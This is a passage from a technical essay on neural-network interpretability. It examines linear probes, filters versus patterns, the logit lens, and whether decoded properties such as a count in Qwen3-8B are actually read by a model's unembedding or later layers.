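| Excitation or inhibition | Inferred from neurotransmitters and receptors | The sign of each weight |
| Strength | Number of synapses times an unknown factor | The size of each weight |
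| Threshold | Fitted, as a resting voltage | The bias, if the model has one |
| Response to input | Assumed to be linear above a threshold | Specified in the code |
| Dynamics | Fitted time constants | The order of operations in the code |
| Other influences | Electrical synapses and neuromodulators, left out | None outside the specified calculation |

Exact connection strengths matter especially in transformers because transformers are densely connected. Lappalainen and colleagues tested how well wiring predicts activity by simulating small networks that classified handwritten digits. When they knew only which connections existed, the correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 for networks with 10% of the possible connections and 0.38 for those with 80%. When they also had noisy estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. A map that showed only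 which of a transformer's weights were non-zero would therefore be almost useless for predicting its activity.

Researchers can look up what an artificial neuron reads from its weights. Unrecorded neurons, too few trials and common causes similar to arousal therefore cannot distort the answer. They can still distort a linear probe, which is estimated from correlations.

A system can be difficult to interpret even when its wiring and activity are fully known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, in an Atari games console. Other researchers had reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors from microscope images, and a simulation could reproduce every transistor's state exactly. Jonas and Kording treated the start-up of three games,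 Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviour.

They first removed transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others were necessary for only one game, so a careless researcher might conclude that a transistor was dedicated to Donkey Kong. The transistor was necessary for that game, but it helped carry out some simple operation, such as adding two bits, that the other games didn't happen to need in the same way.

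Recordings were misleading too. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, though none had a direct role in setting it. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six dimensions, some closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals matter to the chip, but finding them in the activity revealed little about how it processes information. An automatic analysis of the wiring had sorted the transistors into several types, although they are all physically the same type.

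Full access can still help. Engineers understand this chip very well in terms of registers, adders and logic gates, and the wiring diagram made the exact simulation possible. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation instead of starting a game, which involves many operations at once. Predicting the next word of ordinary text also involves many operations at once, but someone studying a language model can choose pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

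## What algebra on the weights can prove

If a network is small enough, a researcher can prove from the weights alone that a decodable quantity has no effect on the output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that adds three digits, i, j and k. Its hidden units compute

h₁ = i + j

h₂ = i + j + k

h₃ = k

and its output weights are (0, 1, 0), so the output is just h₂.

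The first and third units have output weights of zero, so they don't affect the output, even though a probe can read i + j from the first and k from the third without error. Those are the intermediate results we would expect to find if the network added the first two digits and then added the third. Suppose the network receives 1, 2 and 3, and we replace h₁ with 9, its value for 4, 5 and 6. If the network used h₁ in this way, the output would change from 6 to 12, but it stays at 6. This is activation patching, except that the zero weights let us work out the result of every possible swap in advance.

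The network does use the digit k, because h₂ depends on it. The zeros prove only that the separate copy of k in the third unit and the sum in the first unit have no effect.

### Directions that nothing reads

The same reasoning works for a direction v in a transformer's residual stream. Suppose that every later read-in matrix R maps v to zero. These matrices include the query, key and value matrices of each later head, the first matrix of each later MLP, and the unembedding. Then for any amount c,

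R(h + cv) = Rh + cRv = Rh

If a direction v is in the null space of every later component that reads the residual stream, including the unembedding, then adding cv to the stream has no effect on the output. The next component receives the same input as before, so it writes the same vector, and the stream still differs from the normal run only by cv. This repeats at each layer until the unembedding produces the same logits.

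Normalisation complicates the proof. Adding something along v makes the stream longer, and normalisation then shrinks everything else in it. If the addition is perpendicular to h and equally long, the rest shrinks to 71% of its size. The proof is therefore exact only if we hold the scaling factor fixed. The exception is normalisation that also recentres the vector, as LayerNorm does, because adding the same number to every entry then changes nothing.

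In large models, the components that read the residual stream rarely share a null space. A matrix with m rows and d columns has a null space of at least d − m dimensions. If the stream has 4,096 dimensions and a head's value matrix has 128 rows, the matrix maps at least 3,968 dimensions to zero. But 32 such heads have 4,096 rows between them, which is enough to span the whole stream. The input matrix of an MLP four times as wide as the stream has 16,384 rows, and unless its weights are specially arranged, it maps no direction exactly to zero.

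So we have to measure how much the MLP reads. Suppose its 16,384 read-in vectors all have length 1 and point in random directions. Each neuron typically receives about 1/64 of a signal of length 1, so the combined signal has length of about √16,384 × 1/64 = 2. For random weights of this shape, the combined length is between about 1 and 3 for every signal direction. Training can make this range much wider, and the combined length may be close to zero for some directions, but someone then has to decide how small a length counts as zero.

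A direction outside the null space can also have no effect, because two components that read it may cancel each other out, or a neuron may never reach its threshold.

### Filters and patterns

The cosine between a probe's filter and a neuron's read-in weights can be a misleading measure of how strongly the neuron reads a property. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) shows why with an example that follows work on neuroimaging by Haufe and colleagues (2014).

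Let s be +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. Let n be something unrelated, such as tense, that is also +1 or −1 equally often. Two activations carry them in this form:

x = (s + n, n)

The filter for s is (1, −1), because (s + n) − n = s. The second activation contains no information about number, but the filter subtracts it to cancel out tense. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2019) describes the same effect in fMRI, where a voxel that contains only noise can get a large weight because it shares that noise with an informative voxel. The pattern for s is (1, 0), because when s rises by 1, the first activation rises by 1 and the second does not change.

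Now consider four neurons that might read these activations:

| Read-in weights | What the neuron receives | Cosine with filter | Weights times pattern | Correlation with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | s + n | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| (1, 1) | s + 2n | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| (0, 1) | n | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron with weights (1, 1) receives s at full strength even though its weights are orthogonal to the filter, while the neuron with weights (0, 1) receives no s despite having a large cosine with the filter.

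If we want to know how much a change in number affects the neuron's input, we should multiply its weights by the pattern. We can write the activations as x = sp + nq, with p = (1, 0) and q = (1, 1). A neuron with read-in weights r then receives

r·x = s(r·p) + n(r·q)

so r·p is exactly the amount of s that gets through. Whether the neuron then fires is a separate matter.

We might instead want to know whether the neuron computes the same thing as the probe. For that we need the correlation between what the two compute over many texts. If w is the filter and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, this is

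correlation = rᵀΣw / √(rᵀΣr × wᵀΣw)

The neuron with weights (1, 1) has a correlation of 0.45 with the probe. The square of 0.45 is about 0.2, so grammatical number accounts for only a fifth of the variation in the neuron's input, and tense accounts for the rest.

Haufe and colleagues' formula converts a filter into a pattern:

p = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

In the example, Σw is (1, 0), as it should be. Neuroscientists use the same conversion on their decoders. For instance, *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes* applied it to a speech decoder to identify which cortical areas contributed. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) derives a shortcut for yes-or-no properties, where the pattern is proportional to the difference between the average activations with and without the property.

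Filters and patterns differ a great deal in real language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had two models reason step by step, then copied activations from that reasoning into runs where the model had to answer immediately. They fitted 150 probes to predict which activations would produce the right answer. The median cosine between filter and pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern had a cosine of 0.99 with the difference between the group averages. The patterns were also more stable than the filters. When the researchers refitted each probe on five overlapping sets of questions, the two least similar patterns typically had a cosine of 0.99, compared with 0.82 or 0.84 for the filters.

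Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to some images of skin lesions and brightened some X-rays of hands. They found the true direction of each change by comparing an image classifier's activations with and without it. At every layer they tested, patterns pointed closer to that direction than filters did, although filters were better at separating the changed images from the unchanged ones.

Patterns can also mislead when two properties are correlated. Suppose plural subjects tend to occur in one tense, so that s and n have a correlation of 0.3. The formula now gives the pattern as (1.3, 0.3), and the neuron with weights (0, 1) appears to receive some information about number, though it still reads only tense. Using pairs of sentences that differ only in number would avoid this. So would predicting the activations from several properties at once, as Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) do in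 *Beyond Decodability*. If the regression includes both number and tense, the coefficients for number return to (1, 0). Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like an ordinary probe, cannot show that the network uses a property.

A neuron's read-in weights are also a filter, so they are harder to interpret than they look. If tense moved the activations along (1, 2) instead of (1, 1), a neuron that responded only to number would need weights of (1, −0.5), even though the pattern for number hadn't changed. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that we can't tell from a weight vector alone which part of the input it detects. In VGG16, an image classifier, they found that directions estimated from data captured more of the information in each neuron's input than the neuron's own weight vector did.

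Several filters may also make identical predictions. In the addition network, (1, 0, 0) gives i + j, but so does (0, 1, −1), because h₂ − h₃ = i + j. Their cosines with the output weights are 0 and 0.71. The shortest filter that works, which a regularised probe would tend towards, is (2/3, 1/3, −1/3), with a cosine of 0.41. The pattern shows clearly that the output depends on i + j, because when i + j rises by 1 and k stays fixed, the hidden units move by (1, 1, 0) and the output rises by 1.

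### What counts as a large cosine

Researchers often do report cosines, so it helps to know what size to expect by chance. For two random directions in d dimensions, the average absolute cosine is about

√(2 / (πd))

which is 0.0125 when d is 4,096. A cosine of 0.05 is therefore four times the average, though it would still explain only a quarter of one percent of the variance if activations varied equally in all directions. Searching through many neurons also raises the bar. Among 16,384 random read-in vectors, the best match for a given filter will have an absolute cosine of about 0.06.

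Real weights and activations are not random, however. If the filter and the read-in weights both lay mostly within the same 100 dimensions, their average absolute cosine would be about 0.08 even if they had nothing else in common. A fairer baseline might be the cosines between probes fitted to shuffled labels and the same neurons' read-in weights.

### Changing the coordinates

Suppose we multiply the second activation in the number example by 10 and divide every weight applied to it by 10. The network computes exactly what it did before. The filter becomes (1, −0.1), the neuron's weights change from (1, 1) to (1, 0.1), and the cosine between the filter and those weights rises from 0 to 0.98. The pattern is still (1, 0), and the neuron still receives s at a strength of 1.

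In general, we can replace the activations h with Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, if we also replace each reader r with (A⁻¹)ᵀr. Patterns change in the same way as activations, so

r′·p′ = rᵀA⁻¹Ap = r·p

The correlation between the neuron and the probe is also unchanged, since both compute what they did before. The cosine between them generally changes unless A is a rotation or reflection, with or without uniform scaling. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a quantity that can change while the network's function stays the same is a property of how the network is written down, not of the model.

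How freely we can change a transformer's internal vectors without changing its output depends on where they are. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that the unembedding can absorb any invertible change to the final vector. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) extends this freedom to all the earlier layers, but that seems to overlook normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its length, because stretching the stream changes that length. Rotations are safe because they preserve the length and the weights can compensate for them. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the read-in weights can undo the rotation before the nonlinearity, and the output weights can restore it afterwards. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) notes that in models with LayerNorm,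 the rotation must also preserve the direction of the mean.

Rotations don't affect cosines, so in the residual stream of an ordinary transformer the objection has much less force than my stretched example suggests.

Yao and colleagues show that we can multiply an attention head's query matrix by any invertible matrix and compensate in the key matrix, so the angle between two query vectors means nothing by itself.

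Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, look for a measure of angle that doesn't depend on the coordinates. They write the logit of a word y as λ·γ(y), where λ is the model's final vector and γ(y) is the word's row in the unembedding. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer the ordinary dot product for comparing two rows of the unembedding.

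They choose a product on the basis of meaning instead. Two concepts are "causally separable" if they can vary independently, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product is one that makes the directions for any two such concepts perpendicular. The version that Park and colleagues use is

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding rows, with every word in the vocabulary counted equally. If we stretch the coordinates, the rows and their covariance change in ways that cancel out.

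This product also connects reading a concept with changing it. The difference between the unembedding rows for "queen" and "king" acts as a filter for gender. Multiplying it by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives a direction that, when added to λ, should change the gender of the next word but not its language. Haufe and colleagues' formula also turns a filter into a direction of change, but it requires recorded activations, while this one requires only the unembedding.

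Park and colleagues also have to assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, its value for one concept is statistically independent of its value for a separable one. Even then, d numbers remain free, and they set all of them to 1 without a principle for doing so. Perpendicular directions are also weak evidence that the inner product has captured meaning. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) takes inner products near zero as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, reports that the orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. This is unsurprising, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

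### Does used information have to be linear?

Filters and patterns are useful only if the property lies along a direction. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a substantial fraction of earlier work assumes this to justify linear tools. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) try to prove it from the architecture. They argue that because attention heads copy information through linear maps and the unembedding is also linear, any feature a model decodes through such a map must lie in a linear subspace that stays the same across contexts.

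The proof concerns a feature whose value a later linear map, with combined weights w, can recover from the activation h. If two contexts have the same value of the feature, w·h is the same for both, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The proof's conclusion is that everything relevant to the feature lies in a subspace determined by w.

But the definition of a "communicable" feature already requires that a linear map can recover it. So the theorem describes linearly decodable features, and doesn't show that every feature a model uses is linearly decodable.

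The subspace is not determined by w either. Saurez and colleagues split h into a relevant part and a remainder perpendicular to w, and say this split is unique. In the number example, w is (1, −1), and we could take the relevant part to be s(1, 0), which leaves n(1, 1). We could equally take s(0, −1), which leaves (s + n)(1, 1). Both remainders are perpendicular to w, so although the weights fix the filter, we need data to find the pattern.

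The linear maps in their argument also leave out the MLPs. An MLP neuron reads the stream linearly, but several neurons together can use something that no linear probe could find. Suppose that u and v are each +1 or −1, independently, and lie along separate directions. A linear probe cannot tell whether they are equal. Two neurons can:

max(0, u + v) + max(0, −u − v)

This is 2 when u and v are equal and 0 when they differ. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not hold for features that work through nonlinear gating, such as those that determine where a head attends.

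Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, but replaced the unembedding with an MLP. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20%. On some training runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and on those runs the linear probe succeeded too. They take this as evidence that a linear output layer forces information into linear form. That is plausible for the final vector, which only the unembedding reads. But in an ordinary transformer, MLPs much like the one in the experiment read the vectors at earlier layers, and they too could use information that a linear probe would miss.

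## Comparing decoded directions with the unembedding

Only the unembedding uses the last vector in a transformer's residual stream. No later layer takes it as input, and attention heads at later token positions use only vectors from before the end of the stack. If a probe can decode a property from this last vector, we can compare the property's direction with the rows of the unembedding to find out whether it affects the next token. Researchers often make the same comparison for vectors from much earlier layers, where it is less informative.

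### The logit lens

The usual tool for this is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 blog post. It takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and save the residual-stream vector h at some layer and token position.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to h, as if the remaining layers did not exist.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.
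4. Check which token scores highest, or where the right answer ranks.

At the last layer, these scores are the model's actual logits. At an earlier layer, they are the logits the model would produce if it skipped the remaining layers.

Since layers only add to the stream, the final vector is h plus whatever the later layers write. If u is a token's row in the unembedding (with the normalisation's learned weights folded in) and s is the final scaling factor, then, apart from constant terms,

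logit = u·h / s + u·(later writes) / s

The lens measures the first term, which is the direct effect of h. It may use a different scaling factor, but that doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. The second term also depends on h, because the later layers compute their outputs from h.

Suppose the neuron that raises the logit of "are" reads grammatical number from a direction perpendicular to the difference between the unembedding rows for "are" and "is". If we apply the lens before the neuron's layer, the relative scores of the two words are the same for singular and plural subjects. If we apply it after the neuron has added its output, "are" gets 88% after a plural subject and 12% after a singular one. The model uses the number direction, but the lens shows no effect until the neuron has converted it into a preference between the two words.

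The logit lens addresses worry 1, that the experimenter's decoder may read what no part of the network reads, but only for the unembedding, which it uses as its decoder. A variant called the tuned lens first passes h through a fitted map that makes it resemble a final-layer vector. This often gives better predictions from early layers, but worry 1 partly applies again because a researcher has to fit the map. The Jacobian lens is instead designed to include the later layers' response.

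### A count that rarely reaches the answer

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, argues that language models count badly because the unembedding does not read the direction that carries the count. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 36 layers and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. Each prompt contained a passage that mentioned one kind of animal several times, along with distractors, followed by a question about how many of that animal there were. When the model had to choose a digit from 1 to 9, it was right 13.7% of the time, barely better than guessing.

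Linear probes did far better. At nearly every layer, they accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the true count (R² > 0.99). Rounding a probe's prediction to the nearest whole number gave the right answer 98.7% of the time.

Garcia compared the probes' weight vectors with the unembedding rows for the numbers 1 to 20. The mean absolute cosine was 0.016, compared with 0.013 for random directions. Cosines tend to be small in 4,096 dimensions, so as a control Garcia fitted a probe to predict the token the model was about to produce. That probe's cosine was 0.115, compared with 0.035 for the count probe in the same test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which the model scored 70%, the cosines between a probe for the answer and the rows for A, B, C and D ranged from 0.31 to 0.48.

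Garcia then trained two parts of the model to count, in separate experiments. One experiment changed only the nine unembedding rows for the digits, which contain 36,864 weights. The other adapted the query and value matrices of the attention heads using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to existing ones.

| Change to the model | Next token, digits only | Free generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 7.2% |
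| Nine unembedding rows retrained | 60.7% | 0% |
| Query and value matrices adapted | 96.0% | 83.1% |

The first experiment did not change any layer before the unembedding, so the final vector must already have contained the count in a form that nine rows could use. The original rows were mostly insensitive to it. This is good evidence that the final vector contained information with little effect on the next token.

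The model with retrained rows scored 0% in generation because it began with words instead of a digit. In a follow-up test, it never produced a digit within its first eight tokens. The original model tends to begin with something like "Let's see, I need to count", and retraining the digit rows did not prevent this. When Garcia allowed only digit tokens, accuracy in generation rose to 59.2%.

The digit rows are also shorter than most rows in the vocabulary, which puts digits at a disadvantage against spaces and punctuation. Tripling their length without changing their direction raised accuracy over the full vocabulary from 0% to 26.5%, about the same as the model's accuracy on the same prompts when restricted to digits. Comparing cosines would not reveal this problem, because cosine does not depend on length.

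### Does the angle explain the failure?

A probe's weight vector and a row of the unembedding are both filters, so the angle between them doesn't measure how much the count contributes to a digit's logit. We can measure that with the dot product of the digit's row and the pattern for the count.

Garcia tested some directions of this kind at layers 31 to 35. The difference between average activations at different counts, which is a pattern, had a mean absolute cosine of 0.038 with the number rows. The mean was 0.040 for a direction found by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. Garcia describes these values as near random, but they are three times the value for random directions.

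A cosine of 0.04 can matter if the activations move far enough. After the final normalisation, a vector with 4,096 entries has a length of about 64, leaving aside the learned weights. Suppose that going from a count of 1 to a count of 9 moved it by 16. The digit rows have an average length of 1.455, so a digit's logit would change by

16 × 1.455 × 0.04 ≈ 0.9

which multiplies that digit's odds by about 2.5 if the other logits stay the same. Garcia's cosines do not tell us how far the vector actually moves.

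Cosines with individual rows can also miss how the rows work together. A set of rows could read a count c perfectly by giving each digit k the logit

kc − k²/2

If c is 3, the digits 1 to 4 score 2.5, 4, 4.5 and 4, so 3 scores highest. This only requires each successive digit's row to have a slightly larger dot product with the count direction, so no row has to point along it. Garcia found a hint of such an arrangement in a related task, where the model had to find the largest number in a passage. The probe's mean cosine with the digit rows was 0.019, not significantly above chance, but its cosine with an axis that orders those rows by value was 0.088, far above chance.

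The behavioural results are stronger evidence against the angle as an explanation. When Garcia replaced the artificial passages with varied, natural-sounding ones, the model gave the right count 88.7% of the time, though the mean cosine was practically unchanged at 0.015. In another experiment, training the digit rows on counting raised accuracy from a baseline of 24.5% to 51.5%, while the cosine rose only to 0.028, still below 0.032, the highest value that Garcia treats as perpendicular. If a model can count well or badly at the same angle, we can't infer from the angle that it will fail.

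Some information about the count also reaches the output in the unmodified model. Garcia applied the logit lens at the last token of the prompt, using passages with one of six possible counts. Its accuracy began to rise at layer 22 and peaked at 41.6% at layer 26, compared with 17% for always guessing the same count. (These passages differ from those used for the 13.7% baseline, so the two figures aren't comparable.) Accuracy reached about 73% for counts of 1 to 3. It never exceeded about 10% for a count of 12, though Qwen3 writes 12 as two tokens, which makes that count harder to detect with a single-token test.

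So the later layers do convert some of the count into a preference for the right digit. The LoRA experiment improved this conversion without turning the early count direction towards the digit rows. After the model had learned to count, the lens's accuracy at the last layer had risen from 9.3% to 71.8%, while the cosine at layer 2 had gone from 0.009 to 0.007. Closer alignment with the unembedding at layer 2 wasn't necessary because the 33 remaining layers could still convert the count.

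### An unembedding that learns late

A model has to learn its unembedding too, and early in training the unembedding can lag behind the other layers. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied this mainly in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. Between two saved copies, a token's logit h·u changes by

Δh·u + h·Δu + Δh·Δu

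A model may therefore start to give the right answer because its final vectors have changed, its unembedding has changed, or both.

One test by He and colleagues was subject–verb agreement, as in "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are". After 512 steps of training, less than half a percent of the total, a probe on the final vectors of the largest Pythia model they studied could classify the subject as singular or plural with almost no mistakes. Yet the model chose between the two verb forms no better than chance. They then kept the vectors fixed and swapped in unembeddings from other points in training. Even the best of the intermediate unembeddings did no better than chance, so the vectors had to change before any of these unembeddings could select the right verb form.

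In a smaller model after 1,000 training steps, replacing the model's own unembedding with the final one raised accuracy at choosing the right verb from 80.0% to 92.5% on the same vectors. But when the researchers rotated the final unembedding to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. A rotation preserves the angles between rows, so the improvement depended on where the final rows pointed, not just on the angles between them.

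Ordinary text gave clearer evidence that the unembedding itself lagged behind the vectors. The unembedding from step 1,000 predicted the next token from step 256's vectors better than step 256's own unembedding did, and a later unembedding still did better after the researchers corrected for rotation. The unembedding reorganised most between about steps 512 and 1,600. Around this time, its rows also came to separate categories of words, such as nouns for animals.

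He and colleagues tested whether the unembedding's learning speed caused the early gap between what a probe could decode and what the model's outputs expressed. They trained small models that differed only in the unembedding's learning rate. The gap was larger when the unembedding learned more slowly. It closed by step 1,024 at the normal and fast rates and by step 2,048 at the slow rate, and the final losses were almost the same. They trained only one model at each setting, and changing the unembedding's learning rate also changed the hidden vectors, but the experiment shows that such a gap can be temporary.

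Garcia suggests that a gap might last because digits in ordinary text mostly occur in dates, lists and other places where the next digit is unrelated to the number of objects in the passage. Training on such text therefore does little to turn the digit rows towards the count. Consistent with this, 3,000 steps of training on arithmetic left the cosine at about 0.01, whereas training on counting increased it.

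Garcia also argues that once the rows are perpendicular to the count direction, the gradient along that direction is close to zero, so they stay perpendicular. This doesn't follow. If a token's predicted probability is p, and y is 1 when it is the correct next token and 0 otherwise, the gradient for its row is

(p − y)h

The component of this gradient along the count direction depends on the prediction error and on h's component along that direction. The row's current angle to the count direction affects it only through p. Training will therefore turn a perpendicular row whenever the row's prediction errors vary with the count, as they presumably did during the counting practice.

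### Probe, lens and behaviour on the same sentences

In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who is to leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. A model that always picks the nearest name gets the first sentence right and the second wrong. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) uses 48 sentences like these in English, Chinese and German to compare three measures in seven models: whether the model answers correctly, whether the logit lens prefers the right name, and whether a linear probe can identify it.

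| Model | Behaviour | Best lens layer | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 51.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 79.2% | 79.2% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B Base | 57.3% | 68.8% | 81.2% |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 56.2% | 60.4% | 60.4% |

In every model, the probe did at least as well as the lens, and the lens at least as well as the model's answers. The gap was widest for sentences like the one with "promised". In one version of the task, Qwen3-14B chose the right interpretation of these sentences 58.3% of the time, while a probe made no mistakes.

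Some of this ordering comes from the method. Lu and colleagues report the best layer for the lens and the best combination of layer and token positions for the probe, while behaviour is an average over two tasks. If the lens's choices were random on 48 sentences at each of 28 independent layers, its best layer would typically score about 64%. Real layers resemble one another, so choosing the best one raises the score less, but 66.7% is still weak evidence that the right name can be read out with the unembedding. The researchers also applied the lens to the sentence without the question, so a high score for "John" might reflect something other than who is leaving. Their formula also omits the final normalisation, whose learned weights could change which of two names scores higher.

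A probe could learn that "promised" goes with the first name even if the model has not computed who is leaving. When Lu and colleagues tested probes on verbs left out of the fitting, the probes for these sentences did much worse in the six smaller models, but in Qwen3-14B accuracy stayed close to 95% with one choice of token positions. The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's behaviour is therefore most convincing in Qwen3-14B, where the probe's success does not depend on recognising particular verbs.

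The probe did not always work best at the layer where the information had the most effect. Copying activations between sentences helped most at or near the probe's best layer in the two models without instruction tuning, but about ten layers later in the two instruction-tuned models. Adding the probe's direction to the activations had no effect on the answers in the one model tested.

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) found a similar gap with prompts that contradict common sense, such as one describing a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Across eight models, a probe identified the answer that followed from the prompt at least 96.9% of the time. The logit lens scored between 50% and 58%, and the models' yes-or-no answers were right between 35% and 53% of the time. However, a model can answer correctly with the same unembedding when the question is asked differently.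 A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 98.8% of the time when asked to choose between options A and B, each showing one direction of cause and effect, compared with 26.3% for the ordinary question.

Ding and Zhang also tested whether the model used the direction that separates paired questions with opposite answers. Removing it at a late layer eliminated 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for the two questions in a pair, while removing a random direction eliminated less than 1%. So the model was using the direction, though pushing activations along it hardly changed the yes-or-no answers. The removal test used only questions that agreed with common sense, so it doesn't show how the model processed the questions it got wrong.

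### Vectors that act through later layers

A function vector is a direction that makes a model perform a task when added to the residual stream. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) made such vectors for 12 tasks in six models. To make the vector for naming a country's capital, Nadaf took the average activation on prompts with examples of countries and their capitals and subtracted the average on prompts without examples. Nadaf then added a multiple of this difference to the residual stream while the model read a new country's name.

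Adding this vector at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B made the model name the right capital 88% of the time. In the unmodified model, the logit lens had the right answer among its top ten tokens no more than 5.6% of the time at any layer. Using a threshold of 10% for both measures, Nadaf found that steering succeeded where the lens failed in ten of the 72 combinations of task and model, and that the lens succeeded where steering failed in three.

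These figures probably exaggerate the difference. Steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few tokens, usually five, whereas the lens counted as a success only if it gave the answer's first token as the next token. Nadaf also applied the lens after adding the capital vector, and it still succeeded at most 7.8% of the time. At the last layer the lens is the model's own output, so it should have succeeded whenever the model gave the capital as its next token. Most of the right answers may have come a token or two later.

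Multiplying the function vectors themselves by the unembedding gives a stronger result. Even for vectors that steered with more than 90% accuracy, the 50 highest-scoring tokens were mostly unrelated fragments such as "deo" and "oman", and on average at most 3.5% of them were right answers to the task. This makes sense because the same vector has to produce "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy, which it can't do by raising the logit of a fixed answer. Later layers have to combine it with the name of the country. A function vector can therefore determine the model's output even when few of its highest-scoring tokens are right answers.

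### Neurons that act through normalisation

Some neurons can change the output without pointing along a token's unembedding direction or relying on a later layer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes these "entropy neurons", which have unusually large output weights but write mostly along directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. They change the output by making the final vector longer.

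Suppose the final vector is x, and a neuron adds a vector z that is perpendicular to x and that the unembedding maps to zero. Normalisation then shrinks every logit by the factor

‖x‖ / √(‖x‖² + ‖z‖²)

If x and z are equally long, a lead of 2 logits for "are" over "is" becomes a lead of 1.41. If these were the only two words to choose from, the probability of "are" would fall from 88% to 80%. The order of the tokens doesn't change.

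The cosine between z and every row of the unembedding would be zero. Applying the lens to z alone would be no more informative, because the effect depends on adding z to x. A property that switched such a neuron on could therefore change the model's confidence without favouring any particular word.

### What misalignment rules out

For the final vector, the comparison can settle a narrow question. Let p be the pattern for grammatical number. If

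p·(u_are − u_is) = 0

then moving the vector along p cannot change which of the two words has the higher logit at that position. If the scaling factor also stays the same, it cannot change their relative odds. We need the difference between the rows because raising both logits equally would not affect the choice. A small product rules out only a large effect, and how small it has to be depends on how far the property moves the vector.

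This conclusion applies to one token. In a chat format, Qwen3-8B gave the right digit as its first token only 22% of the time in Garcia's test, because it usually began with a marker that opens its reasoning. By the end of its response, it had the right count 91% of the time. It may have counted again as it wrote, or attention heads at later positions may have retrieved the count from earlier layers.

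Alignment with the unembedding doesn't guarantee that a property influences the answer, either. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed models images and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. The logits for "yes" and "no" mainly revealed what affected the answer, such as noise in the image. Probes given more of the highest logits could also recover the sphere's size and material, which the question hadn't mentioned. These details had passed through the unembedding and changed the scores of words that the model was unlikely to say.

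If a direction decoded at an earlier layer does not align with the unembedding vectors of the tokens in question, this shows only that the property has little direct effect on those tokens. The comparison does not test whether any attention head or MLP neuron in between reads the property. To test that for the count at layer 2 of Qwen3-8B, we would have to compare its direction with the read-in weights of the 33 layers that follow.

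## Comparing decoded directions with the read-in weights of later layers

More than 1,000 attention heads and about 400,000 MLP neurons come after layer 2 of Qwen3-8B, and any of them could read the count. Checking them takes only matrix multiplication, but the calculation differs between neurons and heads, because a head can use a direction in three ways.

### How neurons and heads read a direction

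For an MLP neuron, we can use either of the two measures from the algebra above, r·p (its read-in weights times the pattern) or the correlation between its input and the probe's output. Many researchers have instead used the plain cosine between r and the probe's filter. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests how much this choice matters, although it compares probes with one another, not with neurons. Plain cosines explained 56% of the variation in how well truthfulness probes transferred to other kinds of data. Cosines weighted by the covariance of the activations, the correlation formula given earlier, explained 98%. The activations had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so a plain cosine gives a lot of weight to dimensions in which the activations barely vary.

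Neurons in gated MLPs have two read-in vectors, r_up and r_gate. If u = r_up·h and g = r_gate·h, the neuron's activity is σ(g)u. When g is large, σ(g) is close to g, and

gu = [(u + g)² − (u − g)²] / 4

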